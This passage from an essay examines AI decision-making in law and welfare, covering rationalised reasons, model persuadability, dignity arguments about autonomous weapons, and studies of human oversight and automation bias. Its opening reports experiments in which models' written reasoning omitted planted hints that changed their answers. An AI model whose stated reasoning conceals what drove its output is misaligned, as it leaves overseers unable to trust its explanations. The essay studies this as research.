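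Experiments support him. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted hints at the answer in test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but these results show that a coherent chain of reasoning can leave out what determined the answer.

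Human judges can also give reasons that leave out what influenced their decisions. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges each decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges and precedent did not, but the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the experiment with the model GPT-4o, which was influenced by precedent and not by sympathy, as law students had been. Posner and Saran could not prompt it into behaving like the judges.

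With 31 judges and a single case, the experiment cannot show how often this happens in real courts. But it does refute the simple view that humans explain their decisions while machines make up explanations. On this evidence, GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did, though that may not be what people want from a judge. Posner thinks it is partly a weakness, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges.

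Stated reasons remain useful even if they are rationalisations. An appeal court examines whether the written reasons support the outcome, not what went through the judge's mind, and it could examine a model's reasons in the same way. A model is also easier to inspect in one respect, because researchers can rerun it with one fact changed to see what drove its decision, which nobody can do with a judge who has already heard the case.

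Having to write reasons also restrains a judge, who may drop a conclusion that turns out to be indefensible on paper. This restraint is weaker for a system that can produce a respectable opinion for either side on request. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises a deeper objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, arguing that even a model that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide would reach its answer through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, so better accuracy would not remove the problem. This objection is central for someone who thinks a litigant is owed a decision made *because of* the law and the facts, but it may seem unimportant to someone who cares mainly about fair outcomes and workable appeals.

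### Whether an argument can change a model's decision

A fair hearing is meaningless if nothing said at it can change the result. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. They tested language models on 15 hard cases on which the appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of other or related models then decided who should win.

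All 20 versions could be persuaded. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent of cases, depending on the version judging. So a language model can respond to arguments, and the claim that no machine can is wrong.

The order in which the two sides appeared also affected the models' decisions, though it should not matter. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order, the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the model. The same models usually gave consistent answers when shown no arguments, so the order itself accounted for much of the change. Eight versions systematically favoured one position, either first or second. Human judges may also be sensitive to order, but the experiment used only models as judges, so it cannot show whether humans or models would do worse.

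These cases were deliberately hard, and models do much better where the law gives a clear answer. In another of Posner's experiments, on which state's law governs a dispute, the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes misread the law or the facts. Posner still prefers a person for close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

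One option is to let machines decide routine cases and keep judges for difficult ones, which is roughly what states are doing with air passengers' complaints. This works if someone can tell the two apart beforehand. A claimant who moved three times in a year looks like a routine case on paper. The difficulty appears only when she explains why she moved, and she needs a hearing to do that.

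## Dignity and the claim to be judged by a person

Suppose a model listened to claimants, gave reasons that an appeal court could examine, and made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced. Some people would still object to letting it decide who loses an income, goes to prison or dies. They appeal to dignity, the idea that every person has a worth that others must respect even when ignoring it would produce better results. In steps, their argument is:

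1. Dignity entitles a person who faces a grave decision to a decider who treats them as an individual and grasps what is at stake for them.
2. A machine grasps nothing.
3. A machine that makes such a decision therefore wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.
4. Humans must therefore make these decisions.

States wrote dignity into human rights law without explaining what it demands of a decision-maker. In the preambles of the two 1966 Covenants they recognised that human rights derive from the inherent dignity of the human person, and article 10 of the civil and political Covenant obliges them to respect that dignity in anyone they detain. National judges have not settled the meaning either. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five different senses. A claimant who relies on dignity therefore has to specify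 what the machine does wrong, and people who make this argument give different answers.

### What the machine does wrong

Human Rights Watch (2025) objects that weapons that choose their own targets reduce people to data points, and *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to profiling in general. On this view, the fault lies in what the decider looks at. The hypothetical welfare agency knows a claimant as a rent figure, a length of claim and a number of address changes. Anyone who decides from those figures alone, including a caseworker, has ignored most of her life.

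Others object to judgment without understanding. On this view, a language model could process the claimant's whole letter about her violent partner and still have no idea what fear or hunger is. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also think automated decisions rely too heavily on what developers can quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. The second point applies better to a fraud score than to a language model, which can read the letter.

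A third group objects that a machine does not feel the moral weight of its decisions. An officer who takes away a family's income can lose sleep over it or feel ashamed years later, and nothing comparable happens to a model. If a grave decision is partly a burden that somebody ought to carry, handing it to a machine lets everyone avoid it.

Progress in AI affects these complaints differently. Richer data would answer much of the complaint about data points. Better models may weaken the complaint about understanding, depending on whether understanding means responding sensibly to what people say or having some experience of loss. Greater accuracy would not address the complaint about missing moral weight, but that complaint is also the easiest to satisfy without a human in the loop, because the official who approved the model could bear that weight for all its decisions.

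### The decision to kill

The dignity argument is strongest for the gravest decisions. The *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013, A/HRC/23/47) examines weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. In it, Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, called for national moratoria on aspects of these weapons, including their use.

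He did not assume that machines would fight worse than soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot an unidentified figure at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the figure fired first. In paragraph 65 he considered whether states might be obliged to use robots that followed the laws of war better than humans. But he thought the first question was whether letting a machine decide whom to kill is inherently wrong. If it is, no level of technical competence can justify it, even if the machines save lives overall.

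Heyns's main reason is that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. He argued that a human being should decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He applied this to enemy fighters, whom soldiers may lawfully kill, as well as to civilians. Human Rights Watch similarly says, in a report quoted by Common Dreams, that the dignity objection would remain even if autonomous weapons never made an error.

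However, people already kill without considering the individual. Artillery crews fire at people they never see, and a shell has no more understanding than a robot. Heyns himself noted that humans would remain in a "wider loop" because they would set a robot's goals and switch it on. A commander who sends such a robot into a street for an hour has deliberated about killing, but not about killing the particular person it kills.

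One answer is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, selects a person, so somebody could have considered that choice and nobody did. Heyns asks for a moment of deliberation only where it is feasible, which allows for artillery and for split-second decisions in a firefight. This answer is defensible, but it supports a narrower rule against machines selecting individual people, which would allow a missile defence system that shoots down other missiles.

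Heyns also argued that soldiers sometimes do better than the law requires, as when one spares an enemy the rules allow them to shoot. Machines built to meet the legal minimum would never show such mercy. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) likewise opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than humans do, because of the importance of the human capacity to act. As Heyns acknowledged, the freedom that lets soldiers show mercy also lets them commit atrocities. A designer could also program a weapon to hold fire more often than the law demands. Whether that would count as mercy depends again on whether mercy needs someone who understands what they are sparing.

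### Article 6 and the Geneva agreement

Heyns looked for a legal basis in the laws of war. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires combatants to have a person in command, and the Martens Clause, a long-standing rule for cases that treaties do not cover, invokes the "principle of humanity". He also reported the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision to use lethal force, so that every death a machine decides on is arbitrary. If Asaro is right, each such death violates article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. The Hague rule is weak support, because it was meant to distinguish organised forces from armed bands, and a force that uses robots would still have a commander.

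The UN Human Rights Committee took a more cautious position in General Comment No. 36 (2018), on the right to life. In paragraph 65 it said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about responsibility. In its view, states should not develop or operate them, in war or peace, unless their use has been shown to comply with article 6 and other applicable international law.

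This is a condition, not a ban. The state that wants the weapon bears the burden of proof, but it could in principle meet the condition with a machine that has no compassion. The neighbouring paragraphs support this reading. In paragraph 64 the Committee said that lethal force consistent with the laws of war is in general not arbitrary, which fits poorly with Asaro's claim. In paragraph 66 it called the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life, so it was willing to condemn a weapon outright. Like all general comments, this one does not bind states.

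On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the parties decide by consensus, they left open whether the instrument will be binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some states objected to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "elaborate".

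The conference president told AFP that the negotiations should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may regulate. If the negotiators keep to that description, they will ask whether a weapon can comply with the existing rules, which would leave open Heyns's objection that compliance is not enough. For now, the clearest international statement close to his view is UNESCO's non-binding position that life and death decisions should not, as a rule, be ceded to AI systems.

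### Huq's case for a better machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision, meaning a requirement that a person exercise judgment after a machine has classified someone. He considers state decisions that allocate benefits or burdens, such as welfare and bail. He tests four possible grounds for the right: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and wider effects on society. He finds that none of them justifies it in general. He does not treat dignity as a separate ground because he thinks the word is useful only once a fuller theory has given it content.

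The closest he comes to such a theory is his demand that the state treat people as individuals. He traces it to Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means, and to a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court objected that the law treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights. But a government minister would have given the order under that law, so the case shows that a human decision can violate dignity. This counts against the view that a human decider is enough to protect dignity.

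Huq's central reply is that officials judge by category too. Even good judgment usually relies on generalisations, and states require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations. A caseworker who distrusts claimants with many old addresses applies a crude statistical model with one variable. A machine can also use individual evidence if someone supplies it. The objection to being treated as a data point is therefore an objection to poor evidence, which can affect a person's decision as easily as a program's.

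He does accept that statistics may be the wrong kind of evidence for some purposes. Suppose a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue now, and a friend who walks past sees that it is. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner made an unlucky guess, but the friend's mistake suggests a problem with her eyesight. Her belief depended on the colour of the screen at that moment, whereas the owner would have believed the same thing either way.

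Huq thinks this difference can matter when the state assigns responsibility for something in the past, because a penalty that would follow whatever someone did cannot deter them. He adds that this does not apply to most government uses of machine learning, which are predictions. But a fraud flag is an accusation about the past, and the claimant who moved three times would score 0.83 whether or not she had cheated. The welfare agency's case is therefore one where Huq admits there is a problem.

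He would answer that deterrence is the state's interest, so its absence gives her no personal grievance. That seems too quick, because she has a grievance about being accused on evidence that would look the same if she were innocent. He would also answer, more convincingly, that the remedy is evidence about her, such as bank records, which a machine can examine as well as a person can.

Huq also doubts that individual appeals to a human help. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to support human review, but people whom the system correctly refused can also appeal, and Huq expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than innocence is. An essay in Psyche, an online magazine,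 gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's correct low grades raised, which increases the total number of errors. Huq would say that the mistake alone did not wrong Taylor, and that the important question is whether the system that classified her was flawed.

This reasoning treats all errors as equally bad. Stopping an honest family's rent money is usually worse than paying a dishonest one for another month, and for a similar reason criminal courts accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Human rights law also entitles the person concerned to the remedy. If the refusal violated Taylor's rights, a state bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights could not meet its duty to her by improving the model for future claimants.

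In place of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Besides producing scores that match real frequencies, the tool must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Claimants could enforce this right in court. No human rights treaty contains it in those words either, but the existing rights to privacy and equality would support parts of it.

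Huq limits his own argument by accepting that machines are unsuitable where good data are missing, where nobody can define what the model should predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. He expected the last limit to hold for the foreseeable future, but language models that discuss ethical reasons fluently have since made it harder to say which decisions it covers. He partly agrees with Heyns on armed drones, writing that one might plausibly speak of an obligation to keep a human in the loop if a human role slowed the spread of lethal strikes without seriously harming a war effort, though his reason is the number of strikes rather than the target's dignity.

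### When people prefer the machine

Huq suggests that a well-made machine could even protect dignity. Welfare claimants often feel stigma, and some may find it less humiliating to give details of their debts to a program than to an officer. Others may want a quick answer. Shany notes in a white paper on an AI bill of rights that people could claim AI services, including prompt access to public benefits, under the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress in article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

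The option of dealing with a human would suit both these claimants and those who want a person. Targets of weapons cannot be offered that choice, which is another reason an outright ban is easier to defend for weapons than for benefits.

### The same refusal from a person and a model

Suppose a man claims housing benefit for a flat that he secretly lets to somebody else. An officer reads the file, which includes a signed statement from the tenant, and refuses the claim. Now suppose a model reads the same file and refuses the claim. Both refusals are correct, and in each case the man receives the same letter explaining how to appeal to a tribunal.

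The complaint that automated decisions reduce people to data points does not apply here, because the officer and the model used the same evidence. The officer may have understood what losing the money would mean to the claimant, but that did not change the result, because the claimant was never entitled to it. The remaining difference is that a person had to accuse the claimant of dishonesty and live with having done so.

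Whether it matters that a person, rather than software, performs an act depends on the kind of act. A widow who discovers that software wrote her friends' condolence letters has lost something, because the letters were valuable only if someone felt what they said. Refusing benefits because a claimant's savings exceed a limit involves no similar loss. An accusation of fraud is a little closer to the letters, because blaming someone involves taking an attitude towards them, and many people doubt that a model can do this. The dignity argument is therefore stronger when a decision condemns someone than when it applies a threshold. Even then, most people would probably consider the loss small compared with wrongly losing their benefits.

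Now suppose that officers working alone wrongly stop 400 payments a month, while the model would wrongly stop 200 and miss the same amount of fraud. Keeping the officers means that 200 more honest households lose their income every month, or 2,400 a year.

The officers and the model will not misjudge exactly the same people. If 50 people would wrongly lose their payments under either, the model spares 350 people whom the officers would have misjudged and misjudges 150 whom the officers would have got right. The woman who fled her violent partner may be among the 150, and she can fairly say that a person would have understood, but each of the 350 can say that the model would have got their case right. A mistake by a person who tried to understand may be a lesser wrong than the same mistake by a machine that could not, but it is hard to believe that this difference justifies 200 more families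 losing their rent money.

In the welfare case, then, dignity has to be weighed against error and cannot be a veto. Heyns treats it as a veto in war. If the 200 extra mistakes were civilian deaths, his position would require accepting them, and his report shows that he saw this implication. Readers who cannot accept it have to give up the absolute form of his argument, though they may still think that a machine should not choose whom to kill just because it makes slightly fewer mistakes.

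Preferring human decisions to automated ones can substantially reduce accuracy. Huq recounts that in 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found them far less often.

### Whether people find machines fair

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments and found that laypeople regarded a human judge as fairer than an AI judge, a difference the researchers call a "human-AI fairness gap". But the advantage did not seem to be inherent in being human, since participants in some circumstances rated a robot court as no less fair than a human one.

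People do not always prefer a human decision-maker. In an online experiment on redistributing money, Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, found that over 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker. Concern about human bias did not explain this preference. Yet participants viewed human decisions more favourably than the algorithm's.

The largest and most troubling of these studies, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), asked 7,651 people in two experiments to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the reviewer eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. The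 gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as fair, so governments have a practical reason to care about these results. A widely shared intuition that a person should decide is also some evidence for the moral claim. But none of the three studies observed people whose own benefits were at stake, and the reactions varied with the type of decision and the group asked.

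A right does not depend on what most people find fair. A person is entitled to a fair hearing even if the public thinks it a waste of time, and people who are satisfied cannot waive the claims of others. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also predicts that the preference for human decisions may give way to calls for decisions by AI, and a right based on that preference would then disappear too.

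The 2026 experiments add a more direct reason. If people's sense of fairness settled the matter, the welfare agency could satisfy its claimants by keeping the caseworker who confirms every flag and telling them that a person had reviewed their case. This would not answer any of the three complaints about dignity, because the caseworker looks only at the score, understands nothing about the claimant and hardly feels responsible for the result.

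## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A caseworker who confirms every flag may leave claimants feeling fairly treated, but honest claimants who are flagged still lose their money. Human review meant to catch machine errors works only if reviewers can tell those errors from correct decisions. Amoroso's case for a positive obligation also depends on this ability, since its third premise is that oversight reduces risk. Researchers have tested the ability in hundreds of experiments, and reviewers do worse than most legislators seem to expect.

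### What a review can change

Suppose the hypothetical welfare agency gives its caseworkers time to examine the 1,000 flags each month. They release 30 per cent of the 400 honest claims and 5 per cent of the 600 fraudulent ones, which rescues 120 honest claimants and lets 30 frauds pass. Of the 850 claims still stopped, 280 are honest. That is 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the caseworkers had confirmed everything. Other release rates give quite different results:

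| What the caseworkers do | Honest claims released | Frauds released | Claims still stopped | Honest claims among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm every flag | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| Release 15% of flags at random | 60 | 90 | 850 | 340 (40%) |
| Release 30% of honest claims and 5% of frauds | 120 | 30 | 850 | 280 (33%) |
| Believe the more fluent fraudsters | 40 | 110 | 850 | 360 (42%) |
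| Release 70% of honest claims and 5% of frauds | 280 | 30 | 690 | 120 (17%) |

If a system stops 400 honest claims and 600 frauds, and caseworkers release a share *h* of the honest claims and a share *f* of the frauds, the honest proportion of the claims still stopped is 400(1 − *h*) / [400(1 − *h*) + 600(1 − *f*)]. This falls below 40 per cent only if *h* is larger than *f*. Caseworkers who release both kinds of claim at the same rate help some honest people, but do no better than if they had picked claims at random.

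In three rows of the table, the caseworkers overrule the model exactly 150 times, with very different results, so an override rate is not enough to establish that a review works. A low rate can be enough to establish that it fails, because each override helps at most one person. If reviewers release 3 per cent of the flags, they help at most 30 people, and at least 370 honest claimants still lose their income.

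The value of a review also depends on how accurate the model is. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, caseworkers who still released 30 per cent of wrongly flagged claimants and 5 per cent of correctly flagged ones would release 3 honest claimants and about 50 fraudulent ones.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Legislators have mostly assumed that human reviewers help. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Of these, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. The texts rarely cite evidence that reviewers improve decisions, and those that discuss such evidence usually express doubts. Ten of the 41 concern American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare, so the counts are a poor guide to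 laws worldwide, but the lack of evidence is striking in texts from so many countries.

Automation bias, the acceptance of a machine's output without proper checking, leads to two kinds of mistake. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors when they follow the system despite evidence against it. A caseworker who confirms a system's incorrect flag makes a commission error.

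Experts are also prone to this bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Whatever their experience, the radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. Green reports that police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

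Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other work. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may become careless. Four in ten of the welfare agency model's flags are wrong, which ought to keep a caseworker alert, but nobody tells the caseworker how the cases turned out.

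American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score in every decision on release before trial. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants, yet the rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then gradually fell back. Green gives similar examples from other places and adds that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He regards these overrides as mostly harmful. A judge might answer that the tool set its threshold for release too low, though the racial differences are harder to defend. The release rates alone are not enough to tell whether the threshold was too low.

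Green also mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect to help staff decide which ones to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

### Experiments on risk scores

Researchers can seldom tell from field data whether an override was correct, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen avoided this problem by using old cases with known outcomes. Their experiments date from 2018 and 2019, before today's language models, but the model they used resembles the scoring tools courts relied on.

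Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online and showed each of them short profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to be rearrested or to miss the trial if released, and earned more for accurate estimates. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. The researchers then counted false positives, meaning defendants who caused no trouble but whose estimated risk was high, with 50 per cent as the cut-off:

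- People without the model had a false positive rate of 17.7 per cent.
- People who saw the model's estimate had a rate of 14.8 per cent.
- The model alone had a rate of 10.1 per cent.

Seeing the model's estimates therefore improved people's predictions, but those predictions were still less accurate than the model's own. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the estimates predicted more accurately than the model. Participants could not tell how well the model was doing on their cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they performed. They also raised the model's estimate in 30 per cent of predictions about Black defendants but only 22 per cent of those about white defendants. Green and Chen attribute this difference largely to participants double-counting facts such as earlier convictions, which the model had already included and which were more common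 among the Black defendants.

Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the model's score, with 1,156 people predicting defendants' behaviour and 732 predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan. In both settings, people were most accurate when asked to write down their own estimate before seeing the model's. But people did not judge the model's accuracy correctly in any version, or rely on the model more when it performed better.

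Green and Chen acknowledge that their participants were not judges. A more important limitation for the welfare agency is that the profiles gave participants the facts the model already had, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost nothing useful to add. The experiments show that people are bad at second-guessing a score from the data behind it. They don't cover a caseworker who phones a claimant and learns something no formula had, such as that she moved three times to escape a violent partner. The agency's actual caseworker sees only the flag, and so is in an even weaker position than the participants were.

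### When people and machines work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

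People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, human or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). The gap was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when the task was to choose between set options, as a caseworker does when confirming or releasing a claim.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates this with two tasks that had the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. In classifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues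 suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

Agencies usually justify buying a model on the ground that it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. Green, drawing on 1980s research on automation, calls this an impossible task. The pooled results suggest that reviewers are least useful where the case for using a model is strongest.

Studies of newer AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on much less data, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and the researchers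 checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it applies to a caseworker who uses a language model to read claimants' letters, but only indirectly to one who sees a fraud score.

Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts how a particular agency's reviewers would do. In the 2026 data, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task. This finding was exploratory, and the researchers say it needs controlled tests. It fits the idea that the agency should have software compare records while caseworkers talk to claimants, instead of having both judge the same file.

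A court or regulator would also have to decide what to compare the reviewer with. If the model could lawfully decide alone, a reviewer who makes its decisions worse is hard to justify as protection against error. If the law forbids the model to decide alone, the realistic alternative is a caseworker without a model, who usually performs worse than a caseworker with one. Anyone who cites the negative figures against human oversight is assuming that the model could lawfully decide alone.

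### Professionals and a biased system

Reviewers might at least stop a system from discriminating. To test this, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2023).

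Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sum-solving task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more for choosing those who had done well. Some professionals worked alone, while others received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

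The warning made no measurable difference, as participants followed the fair and generic AI systems equally. Working alone, they had slightly favoured women over men. With the fair AI that gap disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians. Neither group followed its AI closely, although most participants would have earned significantly more by doing so. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias, though reviewers who distrust a system can apparently still adopt its bias.

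In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they saw their role as representing their employer's view, and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent all 1,411 people, but their answers suggest why telling staff that a system discriminates may not be enough.

### Time pressure and the cost of disagreeing

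Most of these experiments gave participants as long as they wanted and did not punish them for disagreeing with the machine. Workplaces usually allow less time and less freedom to disagree. At ten minutes a flag, the welfare agency's 1,000 flags take about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one full-time caseworker. Reading the letters and phoning the claimant might take half an hour per flag, and the agency would then need three caseworkers to finish in the same month. If it employs only one, its own staffing decision prevents all the claims from being examined properly.

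Operators may also decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct, as the EDPS points out. Caseworkers in the welfare agency run a greater risk by clearing a fraudster, which they do under their own name, than by confirming a wrong flag, since the claimant may never complain and the mistake looks like the model's.

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), an experiment on bail decisions, found that paying participants for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the machine's advice, but paying them to follow the advice did. This suggests that incentives to agree with the machine matter more than a general wish to be accurate. Staff are therefore likely to agree with a model if their agency praises them for clearing cases quickly or questions them only when they disagree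 with it.

Paperwork can also discourage reviewers from overriding a system. Some American agencies require staff to justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, and Green thinks researchers should test whether this improves decisions. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding the system when they doubt they can explain their reasons. An agency could avoid treating overrides and confirmations differently by also asking for a written reason whenever staff confirm a flag.

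### Conditions for effective oversight

People who defend human oversight reply that most reviewers have never had a fair chance. Sterz and colleagues set out what they would need. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work, or an objection that management always ignores, does not count.
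- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a hopelessly dull job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risks. Someone who wants to clear the queue, or who dislikes foreigners, does not meet this condition.

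Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they treat it as something that helps a person meet the conditions. Training, for example, can improve a reviewer's knowledge and attention. The EU's data protection authorities, however, ask for competence directly when they interpret Article 22.

The welfare agency's caseworker has the power to release a claim but lacks epistemic access, because the screen shows a flag and no evidence about the claimant. By the six-hundredth flag of the month, the caseworker probably lacks self-control too. Better job design could help with the last two conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into work design, recommends making the job satisfying enough that people want to do it well.

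A person with the power, knowledge, control and will to reduce a risk will almost by definition reduce it, so the open question is whether ordinary staff can meet these four conditions. Green doubts several of the usual remedies. He cites studies showing that training reduces automation bias without removing it, and that explanations can make people trust a system more even when it is wrong. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is slightly more encouraging, since explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though this finding was also exploratory.

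Some methods refer only uncertain cases to human reviewers. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that will contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. If the set for a claim contains only "honest" or only "fraud", the system decides, and if it contains both, a person chooses. In some tasks this gave better results than people achieved unaided. The EDPS suggests that a system for assessing welfare eligibility should pass a case to a human when the records conflict.

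However, the guarantee holds on average across claims, not equally for every kind of claimant. If a woman fled a violent partner, her data may look like clear fraud, in which case the system would put only "fraud" in her set and no person would see her file. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will identify the unusual cases it should hand over. The agency would still need some way for claimants to request human review.

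### Justifying the system before using it

Green concludes that legislators should stop relying on individual reviewers as the main safeguard. He argues that even a perfect reviewer could make an unjust system look acceptable, and that requirements for human review let officials who chose a bad system blame the staff who operate it. He would replace these requirements with institutional oversight in two stages.

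In the first stage, the agency must justify the system in writing, showing that the use should not be banned outright, as Green thinks police facial recognition should be. The agency then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on testing for that task, openness about code and data, and how much harm an error would do. A trustworthy algorithm can largely make the decision if little discretion is needed. If the decision needs discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

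If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also produce evidence that they can. Green suggests running cheap experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring the system after launch. In the proposal's second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the system starts. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

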